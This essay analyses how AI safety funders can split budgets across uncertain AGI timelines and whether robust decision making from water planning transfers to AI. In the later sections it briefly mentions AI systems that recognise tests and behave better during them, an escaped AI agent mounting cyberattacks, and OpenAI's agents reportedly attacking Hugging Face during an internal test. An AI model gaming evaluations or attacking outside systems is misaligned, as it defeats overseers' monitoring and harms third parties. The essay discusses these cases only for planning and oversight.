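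Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than the fast forecasts imply. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, so its experts may also have changed their dates since. A funder would struggle to justify leaving either 2027 or 2050 out of its set of scenarios.

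### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that planners should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates rather than back either short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are unsure themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the forecast of his that Ord uses has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own interval for AI that transforms the world is from three to a hundred years away, with a median of 2038.

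Ord warns against two mistakes. A government minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to pick whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption because the experts also think it might not erupt. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but Ord thinks it probably won't until powerful AI is nearly here, when only crude responses will be left.

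Some projects are worth starting even if they might finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. That risk reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. After METR's report, a funder might put the chance at 60%, which would reduce the expected value to 40%. The book would still beat a quick project if, when finished in time, it were more than two and a half times as valuable as that project.

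Patient work can also produce ideas that people are unlikely to have in a hurry. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) gives the example of American and Soviet arms negotiators who wanted to reduce their numbers of nuclear bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. Countries that agreed to slow down AI would need similar ways to check on each other.

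Ord concludes that the world at large does too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little for late AI. He reasons from probabilities, so his argument supports maximizing expected value over many possible dates, not minimax regret. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the funder's choice depends on which dates count as "early". Ord reads the forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term and 35% in the next. If only the current term counts as early, the chance is well below the 54% at which urgent work becomes the better choice by expected value. If both terms count, the chance is 63% and the funder should choose urgent work.

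The line should go where patient work starts to be useful. Ord makes a similar point when replying to a reader who wanted a more measurable milestone. He cares about the date by which work must have had its effect, and a precise forecast of something else, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would still leave that date uncertain. A funder could set a different deadline for each kind of grant, since training a researcher takes less time than establishing a new field.

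### Dividing the budget by regret

Urgent work pays 60 if AI comes early and 35 if it comes late, and patient work pays 30 and 70. Suppose returns are proportional to spending, so half the budget buys half the benefit. If the funder gives a share $u$ to urgent work and the rest to patient work, its regrets are

$$R_{\text{early}} = 30(1-u) \qquad R_{\text{late}} = 35u$$

Raising $u$, the share of funding for urgent work, lowers the regret if timelines are short and increases it if they are long. The larger of the two regrets is therefore smallest when they are equal, at $u = 30/65$, which gives about 46% of the funding to urgent work and 54% to patient work. The funder's regret is then about 16 in either future, compared with a largest regret of 30 for patient work alone and 35 for urgent work alone.

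More generally, let $E$ be the advantage of urgent work if AI comes early (30) and $L$ the advantage of patient work if it comes late (35). Then

$$u^* = \frac{E}{E+L} \qquad p^* = \frac{L}{E+L}$$

where $u^*$ is the regret-minimising share for urgent work and $p^*$ is the probability of early arrival above which expected value favours urgent work. The two always add up to 1. The funder therefore needs only the ratio of $E$ to $L$ to find the split, and no probability at all.

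Maximizing expected value over the same table, by contrast, puts all the funding into patient work when the probability of short timelines is below 54%, and all of it into urgent work when the probability is above 54%. At exactly 54%, every split is equally good.

The regret split works like insurance, but how much expected regret it adds depends on the probability of early arrival, which the funder was trying to avoid stating. The split's expected regret is about 16 whatever that probability is. If the chance of early arrival is 45%, patient work alone has an expected regret of 13.5, so the split adds less than 3 units. If the chance is 10%, patient work alone has an expected regret of only 3, so the split adds 13. A board whose members' estimates range from 45% to 65% can therefore split the money with little added regret, while a board that agrees the chance is about 10% would add a lot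 of expected regret for protection it doesn't think it needs.

### How well each kind of work transfers

In this table, each kind of work is worth half as much as the other if AI arrives at the wrong time for it. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disputes that kind of symmetry. The commenter thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at them usually still helps if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines helps less in practice if AI comes early.

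If the commenter is right, urgent work might be worth 50 in the late future instead of 35. The regret split then gives urgent work 60% of the budget, and expected value favours it if the early future has a probability above 40%. If patient work is also worth only 15 in the early future, urgent work's share rises to 69% and the probability threshold falls to 31%. But some urgent work may transfer badly because it concerns AI systems that nobody will use in 2050. If urgent work were worth nothing in the late future, its share would fall to 30%. The funder can look at old grants for evidence of how well urgent work transfers. Safety research from ten years ago was aimed at systems quite unlike today's, and researchers could judge how much of it still helps.

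The same commenter gives other reasons why short timelines might offer more leverage, or more impact per unit of effort. Few people are working on the problem now, the world will have changed less by the time AI arrives, and early arrival is more dangerous. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues the other way, because money, researchers and knowledge have more time to grow if AI comes late. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years.

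This growth strengthens the case for some kinds of patient work much more than others. It helps the case for grants to train people who then train others, because the effects compound. A report on AI policy in the 2040s has no such compounding effect, and a much larger field could write a better one later.

### When the split only reflects the menu

Adding the crash programme to the menu changed the funder's choice under minimax regret, and dividing the budget doesn't prevent this. The programme yields 85 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, so the funder now compares its early results with 85 instead of 60. To make its regret equal in both cases again, it has to raise the share for urgent work from 46% to 85%, even though the crash programme gets no money.

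The share for urgent work depends on how good the programme claims to be:

| Crash programme's early payoff | Urgent | Patient | Crash programme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 46% | 54% | 0% | 16 |
| 75 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 24 |
| 85 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 30 |
| 95 | 0% | 52% | 48% | 34 |

Between 60 and 90, each extra unit of value claimed for the crash programme moves about 1.5% of the budget from patient to urgent work. Above 90, urgent work receives nothing, because an even mix of patient work and the crash programme does better than urgent work if AI comes early and no worse if it comes late. At 90, the mix and urgent work are equal, and each yields 60 if AI comes early and 35 if it comes late. A supporter of urgent work could therefore gain by claiming that the crash programme is worth 85, but would lose the whole grant by claiming that it is worth 95.

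It's hard to find beliefs that justify the 85% share. Compared with the original split, the funder gains about 11.5 units if AI comes early and loses about 13.5 if it comes late, though nothing has changed about either kind of work. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, the funder loses about 6 units on average by switching. A funder who believes in the crash programme and puts the chance of early arrival above 58% should fund it, while one who doesn't believe in it should remove it from the options.

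In the very early future, however, urgent work yields 50 and patient work only 5. Including it moves the split to 56% urgent, with a largest regret of about 20. This change makes sense because the funder has learned something about how patient work could fail. The AI Futures Project's November forecast could have moved the split for a funder whose earliest scenario had been 2030. It would not have done so for a funder who had already included 2027, because minimax regret ignores how likely a future is.

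Two other rules give results that don't change when the crash programme is added as an option. The first is robust satisficing with two futures, which is close to the blogger Zvi's view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would leave or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without one. If the funder requires at least 45 units in both futures, any share for urgent work between 50% and about 71% meets that requirement. The second rule chooses the split with the highest guaranteed minimum, which is about 48 units with 62% for urgent work. The original regret split just misses the 45-unit requirement, since it yields about 44 units if AI comes early.

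The changes that seem credible (better transfer and a very early future) put the regret share for urgent work between 46% and 69%. The share could be as low as 30% if urgent work transfers badly. A funder could reasonably defend roughly equal shares on this evidence, but the table cannot support a figure nearly as precise as 46%.

### Diminishing returns

Maximizing expected value puts the whole budget on one side only because the table assumes that the hundredth grant does as much good as the first. Funders usually make what they think are the best grants first, so later ones should do less good. Suppose instead that the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of its share of the budget. The payoff is then $60\sqrt{u} + 30\sqrt{1-u}$ in the early future and $35\sqrt{u} + 70\sqrt{1-u}$ in the late future.

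| Chance of early arrival | Urgent share, proportional returns | Urgent share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 0% | 47% |
| 90% | 100% | 74% |

Both columns show splits that maximise expected value. With diminishing returns, advisers who disagree widely about the date all recommend funding some of each kind of work. The minimax regret split is then about 49%, and its largest regret is less than 4. Even a funder who puts the probability of early arrival at 10% loses only about 2.5 units by choosing it over the best split, instead of 13.

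Diminishing returns are a better argument for Ord's mixed portfolio than regret is. A funder can keep using probabilities and still justify backing both kinds of work if it believes that each kind has some excellent projects, but only a limited number.

### Other funders' money

When returns are proportional to spending, other funders' spending adds the same amount to every option in a given future, so it does not affect the regrets. But it matters a great deal when returns diminish. Suppose one funder controls 20% of the field's money and the others give 80% of theirs to urgent work. Even if the first funder gives everything to patient work, the field still spends 64% of its money on urgent work. If that funder wants an even split across the field, it should therefore give its whole budget to patient work.

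To do this, it would need to know what the others are doing. Ord thinks people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly against early arrival, but he admits it's hard to know the full range of their work. Another reply to his essay disagrees with him, and argues that too much effort goes into solving the technical problem of alignment and too little into gaining more time. Much research on other problems also assumes long timelines, without asking how anyone would solve those problems on short ones.

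Zvi writes in *AI #196* that people trust him to distribute very large sums of money, but he doesn't present his advice about 2027 as a rule for making grants. Neither Ord nor the people who replied to him calculated regrets or tested a portfolio with RDM. It is unclear whether any funder has published either kind of analysis of its own spending.

A funder's budget may also depend on which scenario occurs. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder, depends on two stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major private donors are also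 heavily invested in AI.

Such a crash would probably coincide with slower progress, and so with the late future. A funder who holds AI shares and plans to pay for patient work in yearly instalments could have only a fifth of the money when that work mattered most. Another commenter told Chen that this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That may be true of emergency work, but in the funder's table patient work is worth more than twice as much if AI comes late. The funder could protect patient work by paying for it in advance or by selling some of the shares.

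### Waiting for better evidence

In the table, the funder spends everything at once, but it could instead hold the money until it knows which future it is in. If money spent later keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its value, the regrets of waiting are $60(1-\delta)$ and $70(1-\delta)$. Waiting would beat the regret split if the larger of these were below 16, which means delay would have to waste less than about 23% of the money's value.

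Keeping a reserve assumes that the funder will learn the arrival date of powerful AI in time to use the money, which Ord thinks is unlikely. If powerful AI arrives within months of the first clear sign, there won't be time to train new researchers, however much money is available. A reserve is more useful for things a funder can buy quickly, such as computing power or the time of people who already have the skills. The funder could therefore spend on training now and keep a reserve to put the trained people to work.

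Forecasts can also change faster than grants. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. A funder who used expected value with proportional returns might have moved its whole budget from patient to urgent work that month, largely because of a report whose main evidence it couldn't see. If the next report supported longer timelines, the funder would have to rebuild the patient programmes it had just closed. It can limit this damage by applying new forecasts only to new grants and finishing those it has already promised.

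### What the payoffs measure

The regret split avoids a dispute about probabilities, but the funder still has to estimate the ratio of $E$ to $L$, and that estimate is as hard to check as the probabilities. If the funder's advisers give estimates from 1:3 to 3:1, the share for urgent work ranges from 25% to 75%.

Advisers may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. The commenter who favours short timelines is most sympathetic to the counterargument that work to improve the long-run future, beyond avoiding disaster, may have more leverage if AI comes late. An adviser who cares a lot about improving the long-run future will assign a much higher value to patient work than one who cares only about preventing a catastrophe, even if both agree on every fact.

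The table also can't be used to score grants that change the arrival date, such as support for a pause, which the commenter who wants to gain more time would fund. The payoffs measure how much good each grant does, not how well things turn out overall. Moving from early to late arrival lowers the payoff of urgent work from 60 to 35, yet a world with more time to prepare may be much safer. To compare a campaign for a pause with either kind of research, the funder would have to score the whole outcome in each future and estimate how much the campaign changes the odds of early arrival.

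## Whether the water and coastal record carries over to AI

The funder had to guess its payoffs, while planners on the Colorado River could calculate theirs with a river model. The best evidence that robust decision making (RDM) works comes from that kind of infrastructure planning, so the case for using it on AI depends on how strong this evidence is and how closely AI decisions resemble decisions about water.

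### What the infrastructure studies show

Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, reviewed 37 case studies of RDM and related methods published between 2010 and early 2020. Twenty-eight were about water, including floods and coasts. About 80% of the 37 demonstrated how a method could be used or explored it as research. Organisations carried out or commissioned the other seven or so, and a commissioned study doesn't always change a decision.

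Bonjean Stanton and Roelich didn't trace whether the demonstrations influenced later decisions, so the 80% isn't a failure rate. They also searched only for documents in English, so they may have missed work from the Netherlands, where planners use these methods a lot.

*Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical demonstration, a trial of a simplified form of RDM with an irrigation district in the Sierra Nevada foothills. Such a study can show that the analysis is feasible for a local agency, but not that it makes the agency's water supply more reliable.

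Repeat customers are a somewhat better sign. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California used RDM on its 2010 plan. According to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, analysts ran an enhanced version of the district's planning model over many thousands of cases. The district later paid for another RDM study, of its 2015 plan, so it presumably found the method useful. But RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes the monitoring approach that came out of this second study, completed in 2020, as "nascent", so the district was still working out how to watch for conditions that should change its plan ten years after the first one.

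Researchers have tested RDM's charts and scenarios in laboratory experiments and a few field trials, though its developers say RDM needs much more evaluation. A trial can show that managers understand or like a method without showing that their plans turn out better. Nobody appears to have compared the later results of agencies that used these methods with those of similar agencies that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because a 50-year plan takes decades to judge and the agencies that try RDM are probably better funded than the rest.

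Researchers also disagree about cost. In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues argue that case studies show the methods can work in real settings without costing more than traditional ones. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that most of the methods take so much time and expertise that analysts usually apply them for decision-makers. Both could be right, since building a model is often the expensive part. Metropolitan already had a model, but for most AI decisions somebody would have to build one.

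The neglect of politics is a more serious gap for AI. Nearly all the documents in the review treated environmental change as uncertain, but only 3% treated policy that way, and none analysed the goals and values of the people involved. The studies therefore tested plans against drought and rising seas, but rarely against the kind of politics that delayed action on the Colorado and ended Louisiana's largest project.

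### Six conditions compared

| What the methods need | Water and coasts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tested model | Engineers can check models against decades of records | Some economic models, but no tested model of companies, governments and AI systems together |
| Measurable signposts | Lake levels, river flow, sea level | Test scores, computing power, incidents |
| A decision-maker with authority | Sometimes one agency, often several states or owners | Each company or government controls only its own part |
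| Time between signal and harm | Usually years or decades | Possibly months |
| Outcomes that people can score | Water delivered, flood damage, land kept | Jobs and growth, but hardly the risk of losing control |
| An environment that doesn't react | The river doesn't react, though its users do | Rivals react, and AI systems may |

Limited authority is a problem in AI strategy, as it is in water and coastal planning. AI is easier in one respect, because a company's managers can stop a training run in a day, while seven states argued for years over the Colorado River. But stopping one company's run may do little about the risk from other companies' runs.

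The signposts differ more than the table suggests. Sea level is easy to measure and directly determines how high a storm tide will reach. The computing power used to train a model is just as easy to measure, and the model's average training error falls predictably as computing power increases. But Kolt and colleagues point out that what the model can do in practice is much harder to predict. They give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Someone tracking only computing power would not have foreseen this jump.

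Scoring lets planners learn from mistakes. A reservoir manager sees every year how much water the system delivered and can adjust the plan. But if the worst outcome of an AI policy is a single catastrophe, the policy can look successful every year until the catastrophe happens.

### Lempert's argument for using the methods

Robert Lempert of RAND thinks rapid change makes these methods more necessary. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) describes 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. He considers some transformation of society inevitable, and says that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. Under these conditions, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He wants experts to use several models instead of one, to keep learning, and to develop robust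 plans with the people those plans affect. In a November 2025 essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, he argues that experts should stop asking what will happen and help find policies that turn out well whatever happens.

This is a general argument, and the essay is mainly about climate change, but AI forecasts fit it well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If $T$ is the date of some event and $i$ is the expert, the total variance is

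$$\text{Var}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(T \mid i)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T \mid i]\big)$$

Suppose one expert expects powerful AI in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast and the variance between the two forecasts are both 25, so the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1 years. If both experts came to agree on 2040, it would still be five years. Agreement would remove less than a third of the spread, and a planner would still need a plan that could cope with a surprise.

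Lempert's other main point is that opponents can agree on an action without agreeing on a forecast. Traditional analysis requires them to agree on assumptions before comparing options, while RDM starts by comparing the options under everyone's assumptions. For example, an official who expects powerful AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 might both support a public register of serious AI incidents. The first might want it because there is little time, and the second because the register will be more useful after years of collecting records.

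Robust decision making is harder when the parties disagree about what the problem is, as in Lempert and Turner's study of the lake. Analysts can let each side measure success in its own way, but the process still relies on people changing their minds as they work together. People may not do that if their position on AI has become part of belonging to a political or professional group.

RDM also cannot be expected to find policies that work "whatever happens", because it can test a plan only in futures that somebody has put into the analysis or that a computer can generate from the model. If surprise is certain, some of it will come from outside that set. Lempert's premise therefore supports keeping reserves and revising plans quickly even more than it supports running more simulations.

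### Planning without a tested model

Steve Bankes, the RAND computer scientist, argued in 1993 that a model can be useful even when nobody can validate it. He distinguished models that can stand in for the real world once validated from exploratory models, which only work out the consequences of different assumptions. This distinction answers the most obvious objection to exploratory modeling of AI, that thousands of runs of an untested model would amount to thousands of guesses.

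Lempert demonstrates this with an example from climate policy that he first studied with the economist David Robalino in 2000. They asked whether governments should rely on carbon taxes alone or also subsidise clean technology. In their model, simulated businesses chose among energy technologies and learned from each other's experience. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, so Robalino and Lempert had a computer search for very different combinations that all reproduced the period from 1950 to 2000. It found 1,611 combinations, and their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

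Taxes alone did better when new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did better otherwise. Even when taxes alone did better, the combination had little regret. A computer search of the inputs that Robalino and Lempert hadn't examined closely then found no futures that contradicted this pattern.

An AI modeller could copy this approach by keeping only the combinations of assumptions that reproduce past growth in computing power, investment and test scores. But AI's history would rule out far fewer combinations, because it contains little evidence about how far automated research speeds up further research, and none about how governments would react to an AI disaster. Two models could therefore fit the past equally well and give very different predictions about both.

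Using many models at once, as Rennels and colleagues did with 100 climate-economy models, protects against relying on a single wrong one, but not against a mistake that all the models share. A government could use an exploratory model of AI to find out which assumptions its strategy depends on, but it shouldn't believe a claim that the strategy works in 80% of futures.

### Rivals and AI systems that respond

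The Colorado carries the same amount of water whatever plan Reclamation publishes, but in AI policy a forecast or plan can change what it describes. Kolt and colleagues compare this to algorithms that predict house prices, which can influence the prices people pay and therefore the next round of predictions. Similarly, a government that announces a race to powerful AI may persuade its rivals to start racing.

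An ordinary payoff table leaves this out. Suppose a country can restrain its AI companies or race, with these invented payoffs.

| Strategy | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better by 1 in both futures, so it dominates. But the rival may choose after seeing what the country does. An analyst can allow for this by treating the rival's way of responding as the uncertainty. If $r$ is the rule the rival follows, the payoff of strategy $a$ becomes

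$$U\big(a,\, r(a)\big)$$

The payoffs for each combination of actions stay the same, but the table now has a column for each rule.

| Strategy | Rival copies | Rival always holds back | Rival always races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Minimax regret now favours restraint, and so does expected value if the chance that the rival copies is above one third. RDM can therefore handle rivals that respond, as long as analysts include those responses in the futures. Robalino and Lempert did this on a smaller scale by simulating businesses that reacted to taxes and subsidies. Isley and colleagues (2015) later used RDM to study how one legislature could get future ones to keep to an adaptive climate strategy.

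Robust decision making works best when the rival has only a few plausible ways of responding. An AI system that recognises a test and behaves better during it is a harder problem, because it distorts the signpost, the measurement planners use to decide when to change strategy. Analysts can include futures in which a dangerous model passes its tests and look for strategies that still limit the damage, but they can't base a reliable trigger on a measurement that the system can manipulate.

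### When conditions change in months

The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000- to 3,000-fold between five-yearly reviews. By comparison, the sea in the Thames Estuary rises about two centimetres in five years at the rate the Environment Agency measured up to 2014. An AI planner who wanted computing power to no more than double between reviews would have to review the plan every five or six months.

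Holding more frequent reviews is the easy part. It's harder to shorten the lead time, since governments have to pass laws and train inspectors.

Waiting for better evidence can also be a mistake. Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread. Suppose a possible fault in an AI agent affects 100 computer systems today and, if it is real, the number affected will double each week. Acting now means repairing 100 systems, whether or not the fault is real. Waiting four weeks for a firm diagnosis means repairing 1,600 systems if the fault is real and none if it is a false alarm. If each repair costs the same, acting now is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above one in 16, or about 6%.

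An adaptive plan can partly solve this by preparing the response before anyone needs it, much as the Thames planners have to secure land for barriers they may never build. For example, a government could pass emergency powers and sign contracts with specialists. Fast change makes this preparation more valuable, but it also means some triggers should go off on weak evidence, so officials will have to accept more false alarms.

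### Parts of the method that don't need a good model

Planners need a good model to calculate maximum regret or the share of futures in which a plan passes, to do scenario discovery, and to set precise triggers.

RDM grew out of several methods, one of which was Assumption-Based Planning, developed by RAND to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. This method requires only a written plan. Planners list every assumption that would make the plan fail if it were wrong, then mark the ones that could plausibly be wrong. For each of these, they look for actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, actions that limit the damage if it doesn't, and signposts that would show it failing.

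For example, a government might plan to have an agency test every powerful AI model before its release. The plan assumes that the agency can hire enough testers, that companies will cooperate, and that models are dangerous only after release. The last assumption has already failed once, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the government can find this weakness without simulating the future of AI. It could require companies to notify the agency before risky internal tests, and could prepare hospitals and power companies for an attack that comes without warning.

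Triggers don't always need a model. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich describe a project at Lakes Entrance, a coastal town in Australia, where researchers used workshops and focus groups to develop an adaptation plan. The plan's triggers were social thresholds that people could agree on, rather than outputs from a model. Legislators could similarly agree that a certain kind of incident, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside company, will automatically start an inquiry. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd, Chessen and Smith treat the crisis itself as a signpost on the way to transformative AI. But a crisis is a late signpost, so the trigger should be a smaller incident where possible.

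*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects methods that practitioners in many fields use when they can't forecast at all, and suggests them for AI risks. Some make a system more robust, and others help people react faster to surprises. The collection shows that people manage without forecasts, but widespread use doesn't prove that a method works well.

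Lempert has worked on AI governance without using a simulation. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop held in June 2024. Its 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They read two scenarios set in 2045, in which AI had helped people flourish, and worked backwards to identify steps that might have led there. They also studied how earlier technologies had affected jobs, growth and monopolies.

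The organisers deliberately left out disasters, so the workshop did not test any policy against failure as an RDM study would. They treated it as a pilot and recommended that future workshops include a wider range of people and formally evaluate whether the history helped. So there is little evidence that even the parts of RDM that don't need a model work for AI, though trying them takes few resources.

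### The AI decisions most like water planning

Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues interviewed World Bank project leaders for *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* and concluded that no single method suits every investment. They suggest choosing a method based on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability. By those criteria, supplying electricity to data centres is probably the AI decision most similar to water planning.

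The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time of the survey. A utility that doubts this figure can test a range of AI demand in its existing planning model. It can measure demand in megawatts and build in stages, and it may have authority over much of what it builds. Like National Grid, it would regret buying either too little capacity or too much. The main difference from water and coastal planning is speed, because a company may finish a data centre before the utility finishes the power line. The utility could reduce that risk by securing routes and permits early.

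Support for displaced workers is also a fairly close match. The same panel's median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the share when the forecast was made. A government can test unemployment insurance or retraining programmes against faster and slower job losses, then watch employment figures and expand the programmes when losses pass a set level. It would need a better model of automation than any it has now, but new data every month would let it correct its mistakes.

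Hospitals and water companies can also prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks much as Las Vegas prepared for a low Lake Mead, by protecting the people they serve without waiting for everyone else to agree. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI agent. It can also practise working this way and measure how well it does before any real attack.

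Deciding whether to train a much more capable model has little in common with water and coastal planning. The company has the authority to stop, but it has no tested model of what the new system will do, and it might not be able to correct a serious mistake. It can still write down the assumptions behind its safety plan and decide beforehand which observations would make it stop. Calculating a robustness score would add very little.
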